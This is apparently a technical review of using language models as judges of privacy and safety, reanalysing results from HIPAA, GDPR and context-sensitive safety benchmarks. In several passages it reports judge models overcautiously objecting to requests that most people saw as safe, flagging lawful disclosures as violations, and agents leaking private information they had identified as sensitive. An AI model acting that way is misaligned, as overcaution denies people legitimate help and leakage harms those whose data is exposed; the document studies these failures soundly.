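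Li and colleagues also count an answer as wrong when their software can't find a verdict in it. That makes sense for a system that has to act on the verdict, and leaving out unreadable answers could inflate the score of a judge that gives them mainly on hard cases. But the resulting score mixes legal judgment with formatting. Suppose a judge gives 20 unreadable answers and gets 160 of the other 194 cases right, for a score of 74.8 per cent. If a new prompt fixed only the format, and the judge had the same success rate on those 20 cases, its score would rise to 82.5 per cent with no improvement in legal judgment. Reporting the number of unreadable answers separately would make this visible.

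### When the judge's mistakes inflate the result

A judge is often used to measure something else, such as whether a new feature makes an agent less safe, and its mistakes then affect the finding. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Remembering More, Risking More*, because they published a detailed audit of their judge.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues wanted to know whether agents become less safe as they accumulate memories of earlier tasks. Most of their agents were office assistants that answered emails, for instance at a medical practice. Each agent answered the same email with and without its memory, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each reply was safe. The researchers attributed harm to memory if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had remembered. A human annotator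 then checked 855 pairs of replies.

| | Human count | Judge's count | Harms the judge missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies without memory | 83 | 114 | 4 | 35 of 772 safe replies |
| Unsafe replies with memory | 177 | 287 | 2 | 112 of 678 safe replies |
| Pairs with harm attributed to memory | 81 | 161 | 0 | 80 of the other 774 pairs |

The judge missed only 6 of 260 unsafe replies. It agreed with the human about whether memory had caused harm in 90.6 per cent of the pairs. But it attributed harm to memory in 161 pairs, twice as many as the human did. At a simulated university registrar's office, the judge did so in 59 pairs and the human in 17.

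The false alarms inflated the measured effect of memory because they were much more common in replies with memory. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the safe replies without memory and 16.5 per cent of those with it. It counted 173 more unsafe replies with memory than without (287 minus 114), while the human counted 94 more. Of the 79 replies separating the two increases, 77 came from the difference in false alarms and 2 from the difference in misses. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 4.5 per cent, the judge would have counted an increase of about 92.

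A standard correction exists for a judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the way the errors enter a measured rate. If $x$ is the true rate of unsafe replies, $y$ the rate the judge measures, $r$ its recall and $f$ its false alarm rate, then

$$y = r\,x + f\,(1-x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{y-f}{r-f}.$$

A builder estimates $r$ and $f$ from a sample that people have labelled, and that sample has to come from the same condition as the replies being judged. The judge called 33.6 per cent of the replies with memory unsafe, while the human called 20.7 per cent unsafe. Correcting the judge's figure with error rates from replies without memory lowers it only to 32.0 per cent. The same correction raises the estimated effect of memory from 20 percentage points to 22, further from the 11 points found with the human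 labels.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this kind of mistake can reverse a result. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma behind by 12.7 points, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it behind by 33 points.

The judge also saw what the agent had retrieved from memory, which may partly explain why memory caused so many false alarms. In one example, the agent retrieved a patient's lab results but didn't mention him in its reply, and the judge still flagged the reply for revealing his information. In another, the judge treated a student's own records, sent to that student, as a leak. The most common error, 78 of 159 disagreements, was to flag ordinary professional work as a violation.

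Al-Tawaha and colleagues acknowledge that their reported rates are upper bounds. They argue that the errors can't explain their main finding, that harm increases as memory grows, because the errors don't depend on how much memory the agent has. There is some reason to doubt this, since the audit found that false alarms were nearly four times as common with memory as without it, and they might also become more common as memory grows. Their tables break the errors down by dataset and type of violation, but not by amount of memory, which would be needed to settle the question. The more basic finding, that memory causes some harm, still holds because the human also found 81 cases of it.

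Measuring agreement between judge and human wouldn't have revealed the problem. For harm attributed to memory, the counts in the table give a kappa of 0.62, which many researchers would call "substantial". In one of Arawjo's simulations, when no difference existed, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a statistically significant difference about 37 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Arawjo advises having people label a random sample from each condition and using the judge's errors on that sample to correct its overall result. The sample should have at least 30 items per condition, and the builder shouldn't have used any of them to tune the judge.

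### The human ceiling

If people disagree about the correct answers, a judge can't agree perfectly with all of them. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), bilingual annotators checked a judge's safety labels on 3,000 chatbot responses in 12 South Asian languages. Kappa was 0.64 between the judge and the annotators, and 0.67 among the annotators. A new judge that scored 0.70 on this test might have learned the habits of particular annotators instead of becoming better at recognizing harm.

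Human agreement is a meaningful ceiling for a model's score only if both figures come from the same kind of comparison. In *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026), people rated the privacy sensitivity of 250 texts, and their agreement with one another had an alpha of 0.39 overall, or 0.54 when averaged over pairs. Models reached between 0.56 and 0.74, but they were compared with the average human rating. Averaging cancels out individual differences, so an ordinary person might also agree better with the average than with another individual. A researcher could test this by comparing each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's.

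### A checklist for reading a claimed gain

- Work out what a judge would score by always giving the most common verdict, and by never reporting a violation. The new judge should beat the first easily. If it doesn't beat the second, check how many violations it finds.
- Look for the number of violations found and the number of false alarms, before and after the change. If the judge is comparing two conditions, look for these separately in each.
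- Count the cases in the smallest class and put an interval around its score. For two judges on the same test, ask how many cases each got right that the other got wrong.
- Check how many times the researchers ran each judge, how much the score varied, and how many answers they couldn't read.
- Find out how well people agree with each other on the same cases, using the same measure and the same kind of comparison.

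## Prompting the judge

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to try to improve a judge, so most builders start there. The main choice is how much of the analysis to leave to the model. A builder can give the model a case and ask for a verdict, or work out in advance who sent what to whom, so that the model only has to apply the law to those facts.

### Four prompts for one case

Suppose Bob's employer telephones Alice, the surgeon, and she emails over his operative report. A direct prompt can be very short:

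> Decide how the HIPAA Privacy Rule treats the disclosure below. Reply with one word: PERMITTED, PROHIBITED or INAPPLICABLE.
>
> Alice, a surgeon, emailed a patient's operative report to his employer, who had phoned to ask for it.

When a direct prompt asks for a one-word verdict, an older chat model can't first write down that surgeons are covered entities and then use that fact to decide. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 write out their reasoning before they answer, even when given a direct prompt.

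Chain-of-thought prompting makes room for intermediate steps. The simplest version lets the model choose them:

> List up to four questions you need to answer to decide this case. Answer each from the facts given. Then write the verdict on its own line.

The model can fit its plan to the case, but it may also forget a step, such as checking whether the law applies at all. A builder can prevent that by fixing the steps in advance, here with the help of contextual integrity:

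> 1. Name the sender, the recipient and the subject, and give each one's role.
> 2. State what information passes, for what purpose and with what consent. Write "not stated" for anything the case leaves out.
> 3. If the Privacy Rule does not cover this sender, answer INAPPLICABLE and stop.
> 4. Look for a permission that fits every fact above. If there is none, answer PROHIBITED.

The "not stated" instruction is meant to prevent an error that *Privacy Checklist* found in GPT-4's reasoning on prohibited cases. When a case didn't mention a condition in the law, GPT-4 tended to assume the condition had been met, and so approved unlawful disclosures. But together with step 4, the instruction might lead a judge to prohibit any disclosure that the case describes too briefly, so a builder would need to test it on permitted cases too.

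Finally, the prompt can supply the flow parameters ready-made:

> Sender: the patient's surgeon. Recipient: the patient's employer. Subject: the patient. Information: an operative report. Condition: sent at the employer's request, with no signed authorization. Does the HIPAA Privacy Rule permit this flow, prohibit it or not apply to it?

Giving the model a completed form saves it some reading, but whoever filled in the form has already done much of the judging. For example, the original description doesn't say whether Bob had signed anything, and writing "no signed authorization" practically decides the case.

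### Reasoning about real HIPAA cases

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared direct prompting with both kinds of chain-of-thought prompting on the 214 real HIPAA cases. They tested GPT-4-turbo and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all far weaker than today's best models. The table gives accuracy for the two chain-of-thought prompts.

| Model | Steps planned by the model | Fixed steps |
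|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 87.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 68.7% | 63.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 70.1% | 73.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 74.8% | 88.3% |
| Average | 74.1% | 73.4% |

Li and colleagues write that the fixed steps beat the model's own plan by about five points, and take this as a sign that contextual integrity helps models reason about privacy. The averages for real cases don't support that. Four of the six models did better with their own plan, and with GPT-4-turbo excluded, the fixed steps were about 3.5 points behind.

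GPT-4-turbo scored 13.5 points higher with the fixed steps than when it planned its own, but most of that gap arose because planning its own steps lowered its score. With direct prompting it scored 86.9 per cent, and it got 26 fewer cases right when it planned its own steps. With the fixed steps it got only three more right than with direct prompting, a difference that could easily be luck.

The fixed steps were also less closely based on contextual integrity than described. The steps in the printed prompt are to find relevant HIPAA provisions, check for protected health information, decide whether the law applies, check authorization and consent, and review security measures. They don't include naming the sender or the subject, so the result is weak evidence for or against prompts built on the five parameters of contextual integrity.

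Accuracy also does not show how the results differed by class. Li and colleagues report Llama-3's precision and recall for each class, which imply the counts below.

| Llama-3 on 214 real cases | Direct | Own plan | Fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, permitted | 80.0% | 74.5% | 56.5% |
| F1, prohibited | 50.0% | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| F1, not applicable | 91.0% | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| Permitted cases judged correctly | 64 of 87 | 57 of 87 | 37 of 87 |
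| Violations found | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| False reports of a violation | 13 | 32 | 45 |
| Inapplicable cases judged correctly | 91 of 107 | 101 of 107 | 106 of 107 |
| Answers without a readable verdict | 24 | 0 | 1 |

Reasoning made Llama-3 more likely to flag a disclosure as a violation. With the fixed steps, it found two more violations than with direct prompting but raised 32 more false alarms, and it correctly identified fewer than half of the lawful disclosures. Li and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting helps only with applicability.

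Even that gain is uncertain, because Li and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong. With direct prompting, Llama-3 failed to label 16 inapplicable cases correctly, but the software may have been unable to read some or all of those answers. If so, the reasoning prompts improved the format more than the legal analysis. Among readable answers, Llama-3 was right 87 per cent of the time with direct prompting, 79 per cent with its own plan and 73 per cent with the fixed steps. This comparison could also be unfair if the unreadable answers came mainly on hard cases.

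The wording of the prompts may partly explain why reasoning produced so many false alarms, though this is conjecture. The prompt for self-planned steps ends with an instruction to determine whether there was a violation, which the direct prompt lacks. The fixed steps end with security measures. A short account of a lawsuit probably contains little about these, and a model might treat the missing information as a failing. A builder could easily test both ideas by rewording the end of each prompt and running the judge again.

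### A wider test with puzzling falls

*PrivaCI-Bench* repeated part of the comparison in 2025 on more laws and newer models. Li and colleagues used direct prompting and a chain-of-thought prompt in which the model planned up to three steps. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with direct prompting, then with chain-of-thought. The last column covers the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cases.

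| Model | EU AI Act | GDPR | HIPAA | ACLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 → 43.5 | 72.3 → 68.0 | 45.8 → 60.7 | 44.9 → 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.9 → 65.3 | 89.0 → 88.8 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 50.7 → 52.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 61.3 → 59.4 | 85.3 → 90.3 | 77.6 → 85.5 | 66.2 → 66.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 → 66.6 | 92.0 → 65.7 | 80.8 → 67.8 | 69.6 → 31.9 |
| QwQ 32B | 78.2 → 75.3 | 80.5 → 90.1 | 70.1 → 88.3 | 55.1 → 55.1 |
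| DeepSeek R1 | 72.9 → 60.7 | 90.7 → 47.9 | 89.3 → 81.8 | 65.2 → 59.4 |

The three smallest models improved in 8 of their 12 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1 did worse on every law, losing 26 and 43 points respectively on the GDPR items. A few lines of reasoning are unlikely to have made a capable model that much worse at law.

One possible cause is the software that reads the answers. Li and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens (roughly 380 English words) and counted it as wrong if the software could not read a verdict in it. A model that writes a long plan could reach the limit before it gives a verdict.

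Their F1 scores make it possible to check for missing verdicts. Besides accuracy, they report micro-F1, which pools the counts from all classes before calculating F1. If a model gives $c$ correct verdicts on $N$ items, and the calculation counts $r$ verdicts in all, then accuracy is $c/N$ and micro-F1 is $2c/(r+N)$. The share of items with a counted verdict is therefore

$$\frac{r}{N} = \frac{2 \times \text{accuracy}}{\text{micro-F1}} - 1.$$

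Accuracy and micro-F1 are equal when every item has a counted verdict. For GPT-4o-mini with chain-of-thought prompting on the GDPR items, accuracy was 65.7 per cent and micro-F1 was 77.7 per cent, so only about 69 per cent of items had a counted verdict. The model was right on about 95 per cent of those, compared with 93 per cent with direct prompting. The sharp drop in its accuracy on the GDPR items seems to come almost entirely from missing verdicts, not from confusing lawful conduct with unlawful conduct.

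The scores don't show why the verdicts are missing. Some answers may have been unreadable, perhaps because of the length limit. The model may also have answered "not related" more often. No GDPR item has that label, so the F1 calculation may have left those answers out. They would be real errors of judgment about whether the law applies.

The HIPAA items include all three labels, so a missing verdict there most likely means an unreadable answer. The same calculation gives these counts:

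| Model, 214 HIPAA cases | Correct among readable, direct | Correct among readable, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 98 of 181 (54%) | 130 of 197 (66%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 147 of 214 (69%) | 155 of 188 (82%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 166 of 214 (78%) | 183 of 213 (86%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 173 of 214 (81%) | 145 of 214 (68%) |
| QwQ 32B | 150 of 171 (88%) | 189 of 214 (88%) |

QwQ's accuracy rose by 18 points, but nearly all of that came from 43 unreadable answers becoming readable. Qwen2.5 may have gained more than its accuracy suggests, since 26 of its reasoned answers were unreadable. GPT-4o-mini gave a readable verdict every time with both prompts and still got 28 fewer cases right when it reasoned, a drop too large to be chance. So reasoning can hurt a judge's legal analysis, although the most dramatic figure for GPT-4o-mini isn't good evidence of it.

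DeepSeek R1's results are harder to interpret. On the GDPR, missing verdicts would make up only about 8 per cent of its answers, far too few to explain the fall to 47.9 per cent. But its reported scores also conflict. On HIPAA with chain-of-thought prompting, its accuracy is 81.8 per cent and its micro-F1 is 38.3 per cent. Micro-F1 can't be lower than accuracy if Li and colleagues calculated both from the same answers in the same way as for the smaller models. At least one of those figures is probably a mistake, so the fall on the GDPR deserves little weight until someone repeats the test.

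The prompt's wording is another possible cause, since this version also ends by telling the model to determine whether there was a violation. That could explain false alarms on HIPAA, where violations are rare, but not GPT-4o-mini's drop from 48 correct answers to 22 on the ACLU cases, where 58 of 69 items are violations.

### Supplying the flow parameters

Li and colleagues also added the correct flow parameters to the direct prompt. Accuracy rose, most clearly on the HIPAA and ACLU cases, and rose again when they added the applicable provisions.

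The gain is real but has at least two possible sources. A clear list of parameters may make a case easier to judge. But GPT-4o had extracted those parameters from the case descriptions, so even a 7B model benefited from a much stronger model's reading. GPT-4o had also split complicated cases into single flows, which showed the judge what to assess. To separate these effects, a researcher could have the same model fill in the form and then judge the case from it. The published gain is better read as an estimate of what good extraction could achieve.

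Li and colleagues tested whether models can identify the parameters for themselves. They wrote four-option multiple-choice questions, such as which recipient a case involves, with 49,280 questions at each of three levels of difficulty. The wrong options were terms far in meaning from the right one on easy questions, random terms on medium questions, and the closest available terms on hard questions. Averaged over the three laws, five models scored about 91 per cent on the easy questions, 83 per cent on the medium ones and 62 per cent on the hard ones, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

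Some errors on the hard questions matter more than others. If a judge mistakes a surgeon for a physician, the verdict stays the same, but if it mistakes an employer for the employer's health plan, it treats an outsider as a covered entity. Choosing from four options is also easier than finding the answer unaided, so these scores probably overstate how well the models extract information.

A model that identifies more of a case's parameters does not necessarily judge more cases correctly. On the HIPAA cases, GPT-4o-mini identified 89 per cent of the parameters and Llama-3.1 identified 73 per cent. Yet with chain-of-thought prompting, Llama-3.1 judged 183 cases correctly and GPT-4o-mini judged 145 correctly.

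### The same request in two contexts

*CASE-Bench* supplies flow parameters in a test of safety. Sun and colleagues took 450 risky requests from SORRY-Bench, an existing test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They gave each request two contexts, one intended to make an answer safe and the other to make it unsafe. This produced 900 items, and the data files store each item's context as a list of flow parameters. In the earlier lock example, the apprentice and the locked-out former partner would provide the two contexts.

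About 21 people judged each item, and the majority verdict was used as the correct answer. The number of people matters when opinion is divided. If 60 per cent of the population would call an item safe, a majority of three randomly chosen people would call it safe 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 21 would do so 83 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues chose the number with a power analysis, which calculates how many judgments a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

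Context had a highly significant effect on people's verdicts (p < 0.0001). The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, but Sun and colleagues describe the difference between contexts as very large in their plain-language summary. They made one deliberate exception, explained in the notes to the data, by counting requests in the category of child-related crimes as unsafe in every context.

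They then had seven models judge the items and asked for the verdict in the three ways described earlier: as a yes or no, as a score and as a probability. The outputs that Sun and colleagues released give the following overall agreement with the human majority:

| Judge | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 86.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 83.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% |
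| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (based on Llama-3 70B) | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% |

With only one figure for each model, these results can't show which way of asking works best. They do suggest that the judges used the context. A judge that ignored it would give the same verdict on both versions of a request, so it would be right on only one of them whenever the human majority's verdict changed. If that verdict changed on 80 per cent of the requests, such a judge could score at most 60 per cent. It could match GPT-4o's 77.8 per cent only if the majority's verdict changed on fewer than 45 per cent.

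The mismatches with human verdicts were most notable among commercial models in safe contexts, where these models tended to object even though most people saw no problem. Llama-3 showed the same fault when it reasoned about lawful disclosures. The fault isn't inherent to commercial models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first overall and GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version.

An overcautious judge is easier to correct if it gives a score or a probability instead of a yes or no. If higher scores mean more danger, the builder can raise the cutoff on the ten-point scale, for example from 5.5 to 6.5, and check on labelled cases how many false alarms disappear and how many harmful requests get through. Probabilities allow finer adjustments, but not every provider reveals them. They are probably less useful when the model writes out its reasoning first, because that reasoning has usually already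 determined the answer.

A score can also be compared with the share of people who called an item safe. Accuracy gives an item that split 21 annotators 11 to 10 the same weight as a unanimous one, so a judge that agrees with the ten is penalized as much as one that disagrees with all 21. Sun and colleagues' code measures correlation as well as accuracy, which gives credit to a judge for intermediate scores on items that people disagree about.

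### Dividing the work between agents

A builder can also give each step of the reasoning its own prompt. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for meeting summaries. Three people discuss a secret about a colleague, who joins the meeting later, and the summary has to leave out the secret but keep everything else. One agent extracts the events of the meeting, a checker in effect judges the information flows by labelling each event private or public, and a third agent writes the summary.

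The study also included a single agent that followed the same steps in one chain-of-thought prompt. The figures for GPT-4o are percentages of summaries.

| GPT-4o | Leaked the secret | Left out public information | Either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, ordinary prompt | 23.0 | 12.0 | 26.3 |
| One agent, chain of thought | 2.0 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| Three agents, best arrangement | 8.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 |

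Reasoning within a single prompt almost stopped the leaks but made the model so cautious that it left public information out of a third of the summaries. Splitting the work among agents gave a better balance. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the bottom row is the best of eight multi-agent arrangements on the same test, and a different arrangement was best for Llama-3.1 70B. The margins of error are also wide, at about five to seven points on each combined figure.

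The results measure summarizing more than judging, because the agent that writes the summary can fix the checker's mistakes or add its own. When that agent couldn't see the transcript, private information was still present after the checker's stage in 33 per cent of meetings with GPT-4o and in 79.5 per cent with Llama-3.1 70B. Measuring how well the checker judges requires scoring its labels directly. The paper's practical advice is to use the strongest model as the checker.

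PrivacyChecker, a method from 2025, also separates extraction from judgment. As *PiSAs* (2026) describes it, the model lists every flow in an agent's context by its five parameters, judges each flow, and removes or generalizes the disallowed information before sending the message. *PiSAs* applies it to groups of agents run by GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate check makes sense because models often leak information they can identify as sensitive. According to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), the work behind PrivacyChecker found that models correctly identified sensitive content 98 per cent of the time yet leaked it in roughly a third of interactions.

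### Prompted judges in 2026

Newer models still become more cautious when prompted to reason about contextual integrity. The 2026 thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* tested such a prompt on agents including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the prompt, the agents leaked less private information and were less helpful. Leakage still fell after adjusting for helpfulness. These models were acting rather than judging, but they showed the same trade-off as Llama-3 and GPT-4o.

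Some recent prompts specify what the judge should look for in each case. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents whose harmless-looking tasks can have risky consequences, gives its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, a separate rubric for every task that lists the actions that would be unsafe in that situation. The judge also receives the agent's steps, its final reply and the resulting state of the system. One unsafe action makes the whole attempt unsafe, even if the agent later finishes the task properly or hands it back to the user.

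On 300 attempts, the judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90.0 per cent of the time, while pairs of reviewers agreed with each other 93.3 per cent of the time. The reviewers saw the judge's verdicts alongside the attempts, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it. Using a rubric for each task shifts much of the contextual judgment to whoever writes the rubric, much as a completed list of flow parameters does.

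A prompted judge can also be too lenient. The judge in *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, decides whether an agent's output used sensitive information from its context. It matched the majority of three annotators in 88.0 per cent of instances. In 38 of the 43 mismatches, the judge missed information that the annotators had found in the output. The rate of missed cases that *CI-Work* reports, about 10 per cent, is a share of all instances, including those without a leak. If half of the instances contained a leak, the judge would have missed about a fifth of the leaks.

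Detailed criteria don't always help a strong judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies, some of which report that rubrics improve accuracy. Another found that the best judges did better without any instructions or rubric, perhaps because they relied on what they had learned in training. A builder can check whether a rubric helps by running the judge with and without it on the same labelled cases.

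## Retrieving the rules that apply

A language model that is given only the case has to rely on what it learned about the law in training. It may apply HIPAA's general protection of medical records but miss the special rule for psychotherapy notes. Retrieval augmentation adds the text of the law to the prompt, but choosing the right text is hard. In *Privacy Checklist*, Li and colleagues count 1,673 lowest-level clauses in the HIPAA regulations, only a few of which are relevant to any one case. A program has to select those few, and if it selects badly, the model may judge the case less accurately than it would with no clauses at all.

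### Making a statute searchable

Li and colleagues first download the regulations and use the clause numbers to build a tree. As in *GoldCoin*, they join each lowest-level clause to the text above it in the tree.

GPT-4 answers a fixed set of questions about each joined clause. It labels the clause as permitting a flow, forbidding one or only defining something. It names the roles of the sender, recipient and subject, the type of information, the purpose and the form of consent. It also records whether the recipient and the subject are the same person, which matters for the clause covering Alice and Bob. This produced 231 permitting norms, 32 forbidding norms and 328 definitions. Two of the researchers and a law student checked and corrected the norms against the regulations.

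The regulations also contain 761 cross-references, and GPT-4 labels those in each norm as support or exception. For example, for the clause that permits disclosure with a patient's authorization, the section on valid authorizations is support and the ban on certain uses of genetic information is an exception. A judge that reads the clause without the other two passages might accept any signed form.

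Finally, Li and colleagues add a dictionary of 54 legal definitions and two graphs that connect everyday words to legal terms. The role graph holds 296 roles. To build it, they took the roles named in the law, looked them up in WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and added broader and broader terms until they reached "person". They then linked legal roles such as "covered entity" to the ordinary roles used to define them. The attribute graph does the same for 211 types of information. For *PrivaCI-Bench*, they enlarged the graphs to 8,993 roles and 7,875 types of information.

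### Why "surgeon" doesn't find the clause

Suppose a program searches for the relevant rule using a case described in everyday language: "Alice, a surgeon, gave Bob the report on his operation." The clause that permits this uses the terms "covered entity", "individual" and "protected health information". The two texts share almost no useful words for a keyword search to match. Li and colleagues report that a search by meaning also fails to link "surgeon" to "covered entity". This is probably because the link comes from a legal definition, not from ordinary usage.

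One fix is to have a model restate the case in legal terms before the search. The restatement might say that a health care provider, which is a covered entity, disclosed protected health information to the individual. These words do appear in the clause. But the prompt also asks the model to write out the relevant HIPAA rules, which become part of the search query, so if the model writes out the wrong rule, the search will target the wrong rule.

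Another fix is to use the role and attribute graphs. A program can follow the role graph from "surgeon" through broader terms to "health care provider" and then "covered entity", and the attribute graph from "operative report" to "protected health information". This doesn't depend on what a model has learned about the law, but links in a graph can't express conditions, so the role graph would treat every surgeon as covered, even one who never transmits health information electronically.

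*GraphCompliance* (Chung, Ko and colleagues, 2025) assigns legal roles based on what each party does in the case. In the paper's example, a company called CloudX processes personal data on behalf of RetailCo. A model uses this relationship and the GDPR's definitions to label CloudX a "processor". The company's name doesn't indicate this role, and the same company could have a different one in another case, such as when it handles its own employees' data.

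### Three ways to search

The first method is BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Li and colleagues use the legal restatement as the query $Q$ and score each clause $E$ as follows:

$$\text{score}(Q,E)=\sum_{w \in Q}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,E)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,E)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|E|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

$f(w,E)$ is the number of times the word $w$ appears in the clause, $|E|$ is the clause's length and avgdl is the average clause length. $\text{IDF}(w)$, the inverse document frequency, is high for words that few clauses contain, so "psychotherapy" counts for more than "information".

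The other two parameters limit the effects of repetition and length. Li and colleagues set $k_1$ to 1.5 and $b$ to 0.75. In a clause of average length, a word that appears once contributes exactly its IDF. If it appears twice, it contributes 1.43 times its IDF, and further repetition never raises this above 2.5 times. In a clause of twice the average length, a word that appears once contributes only 0.69 times its IDF, because a long clause is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

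The clause that applies to Alice and Bob is still hard to pick out after the restatement. The neighbouring clauses in the list share its heading, so they match the query on "covered entity" and "protected health information" just as well. Only "individual" distinguishes the right clause, and that word is so common in HIPAA that its IDF is low.

The second method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A program compares two embeddings by the angle between them, so texts with similar meanings can match without sharing any words. Li and colleagues have a model extract the roles from the case, match them to the nearest roles in the checklist and use those checklist roles as keywords to find clauses. Roles alone may not narrow the search enough, since many HIPAA clauses concern a covered entity and an individual.

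The third method asks a model to act as a lawyer and list the clause numbers that apply. The program then discards any number that isn't in the tree, which catches invented clauses but not real ones that are irrelevant to the case. As Li and colleagues describe this method, the judge receives only the numbers and has to recall what the clauses say.

After the search, a model classifies each clause as relevant or irrelevant to the case and can reject them all. The judge then receives the remaining clauses, with a warning that they may be wrong.

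### What retrieval added on HIPAA cases

On the 214 real HIPAA cases, the three methods averaged 79 to 80 per cent accuracy, while chain-of-thought prompting without retrieved rules averaged 73 to 74 per cent. The first column of figures below shows the better of each model's two chain-of-thought scores.

| Model | Chain of thought, no rules | BM25 | Role embeddings | Clause numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
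| Llama-3 8B | 79.4% | 87.9% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 87.4% | 85.0% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 68.7% | 67.8% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 73.8% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 88.3% | 89.7% | 86.9% | 89.3% |

Retrieval helped most models, but no search method was consistently best, and Qwen1.5 did better without retrieval. GPT-4-turbo gained little, judging 186 cases correctly with direct prompting, 192 with BM25 and 186 with role embeddings.

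Surprisingly, clause numbers alone worked about as well as the clauses' full text. If the main benefit came from having the law's text in the prompt, the two methods that supply it should have done better. The models may have already learned much of HIPAA, so that the clause numbers were enough to identify the relevant rules.

The prompts also differed in more than the rules. The printed retrieval prompts leave out the review of security measures that may have caused false alarms, and they tell the judge to compare the facts with the rules. Some of the gain could therefore come from better instructions. Running the retrieval prompt with an empty list of rules would test this, but Li and colleagues don't report doing so.

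Llama-3's results by class raise a further doubt. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Llama-3 on 214 real cases | Direct | BM25 | Role embeddings | Clause numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted cases judged correctly | 64 of 87 | 74 of 87 | 66 of 87 | 68 of 87 |
| Violations found | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False reports of a violation | 13 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
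| Inapplicable cases judged correctly | 91 of 107 | 105 of 107 | 107 of 107 | 107 of 107 |
| Answers without a readable verdict | 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct among readable answers | 87% | 88% | 86% | 87% |

No search method helped Llama-3 find more violations, and with BM25 it found two fewer. The last row suggests that most of the overall gain came from more answers being readable rather than from better judgment. If Llama-3 tended to give unreadable answers on hard cases, this comparison understates the benefit of retrieval.

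*PrivaCI-Bench* provides better evidence that retrieval can improve judgment on HIPAA. With direct prompting, Llama-3.1 gave a readable verdict on every case and got 166 right. With BM25 retrieval, it got 189 right and gave one unreadable answer. But chain-of-thought prompting alone gave 183 correct verdicts, and the retrieval prompt also asks for reasoning, so the rules themselves may have added only about six. On the same comparison, Mistral gained nine correct verdicts from retrieval and Qwen2.5 lost two.

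### The same method on other laws

In the 2025 study, Li and colleagues used BM25 on three laws. Each cell gives accuracy with direct prompting, then with retrieval.

| Model | HIPAA | GDPR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.8 → 65.0 | 72.3 → 43.4 | 49.8 → 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.7 → 71.5 | 89.0 → 82.4 | 49.9 → 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 77.6 → 88.3 | 85.3 → 76.6 | 61.3 → 53.5 |

Retrieval helped all three models on HIPAA and hurt all three on the GDPR. On the AI Act it hurt two. The third, Qwen2.5, did better with retrieval than with direct prompting, but stayed well below the 65.3 per cent it reached with chain of thought. Li and colleagues did not run retrieval on GPT-4o-mini, QwQ or DeepSeek R1, so this table can't show whether a stronger judge would have ignored the unhelpful rules.

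Missing verdicts explain some of the losses. The F1 calculation from the previous section suggests that Qwen2.5 was right on about 90 per cent of the GDPR items where its verdict was counted, with or without retrieval. For Llama-3.1, the same figure fell from 86 to 78 per cent with retrieval, which seems to have made its legal judgment worse.

Qwen2.5's errors on the AI Act follow a pattern similar to Llama-3's on HIPAA. It identified 86 per cent of the prohibited cases with chain of thought but only 55 per cent with retrieval, while its recall on the other two classes hardly changed. About 340 of its 3,000 answers with retrieval had no verdict that was counted, which may explain part of the drop.

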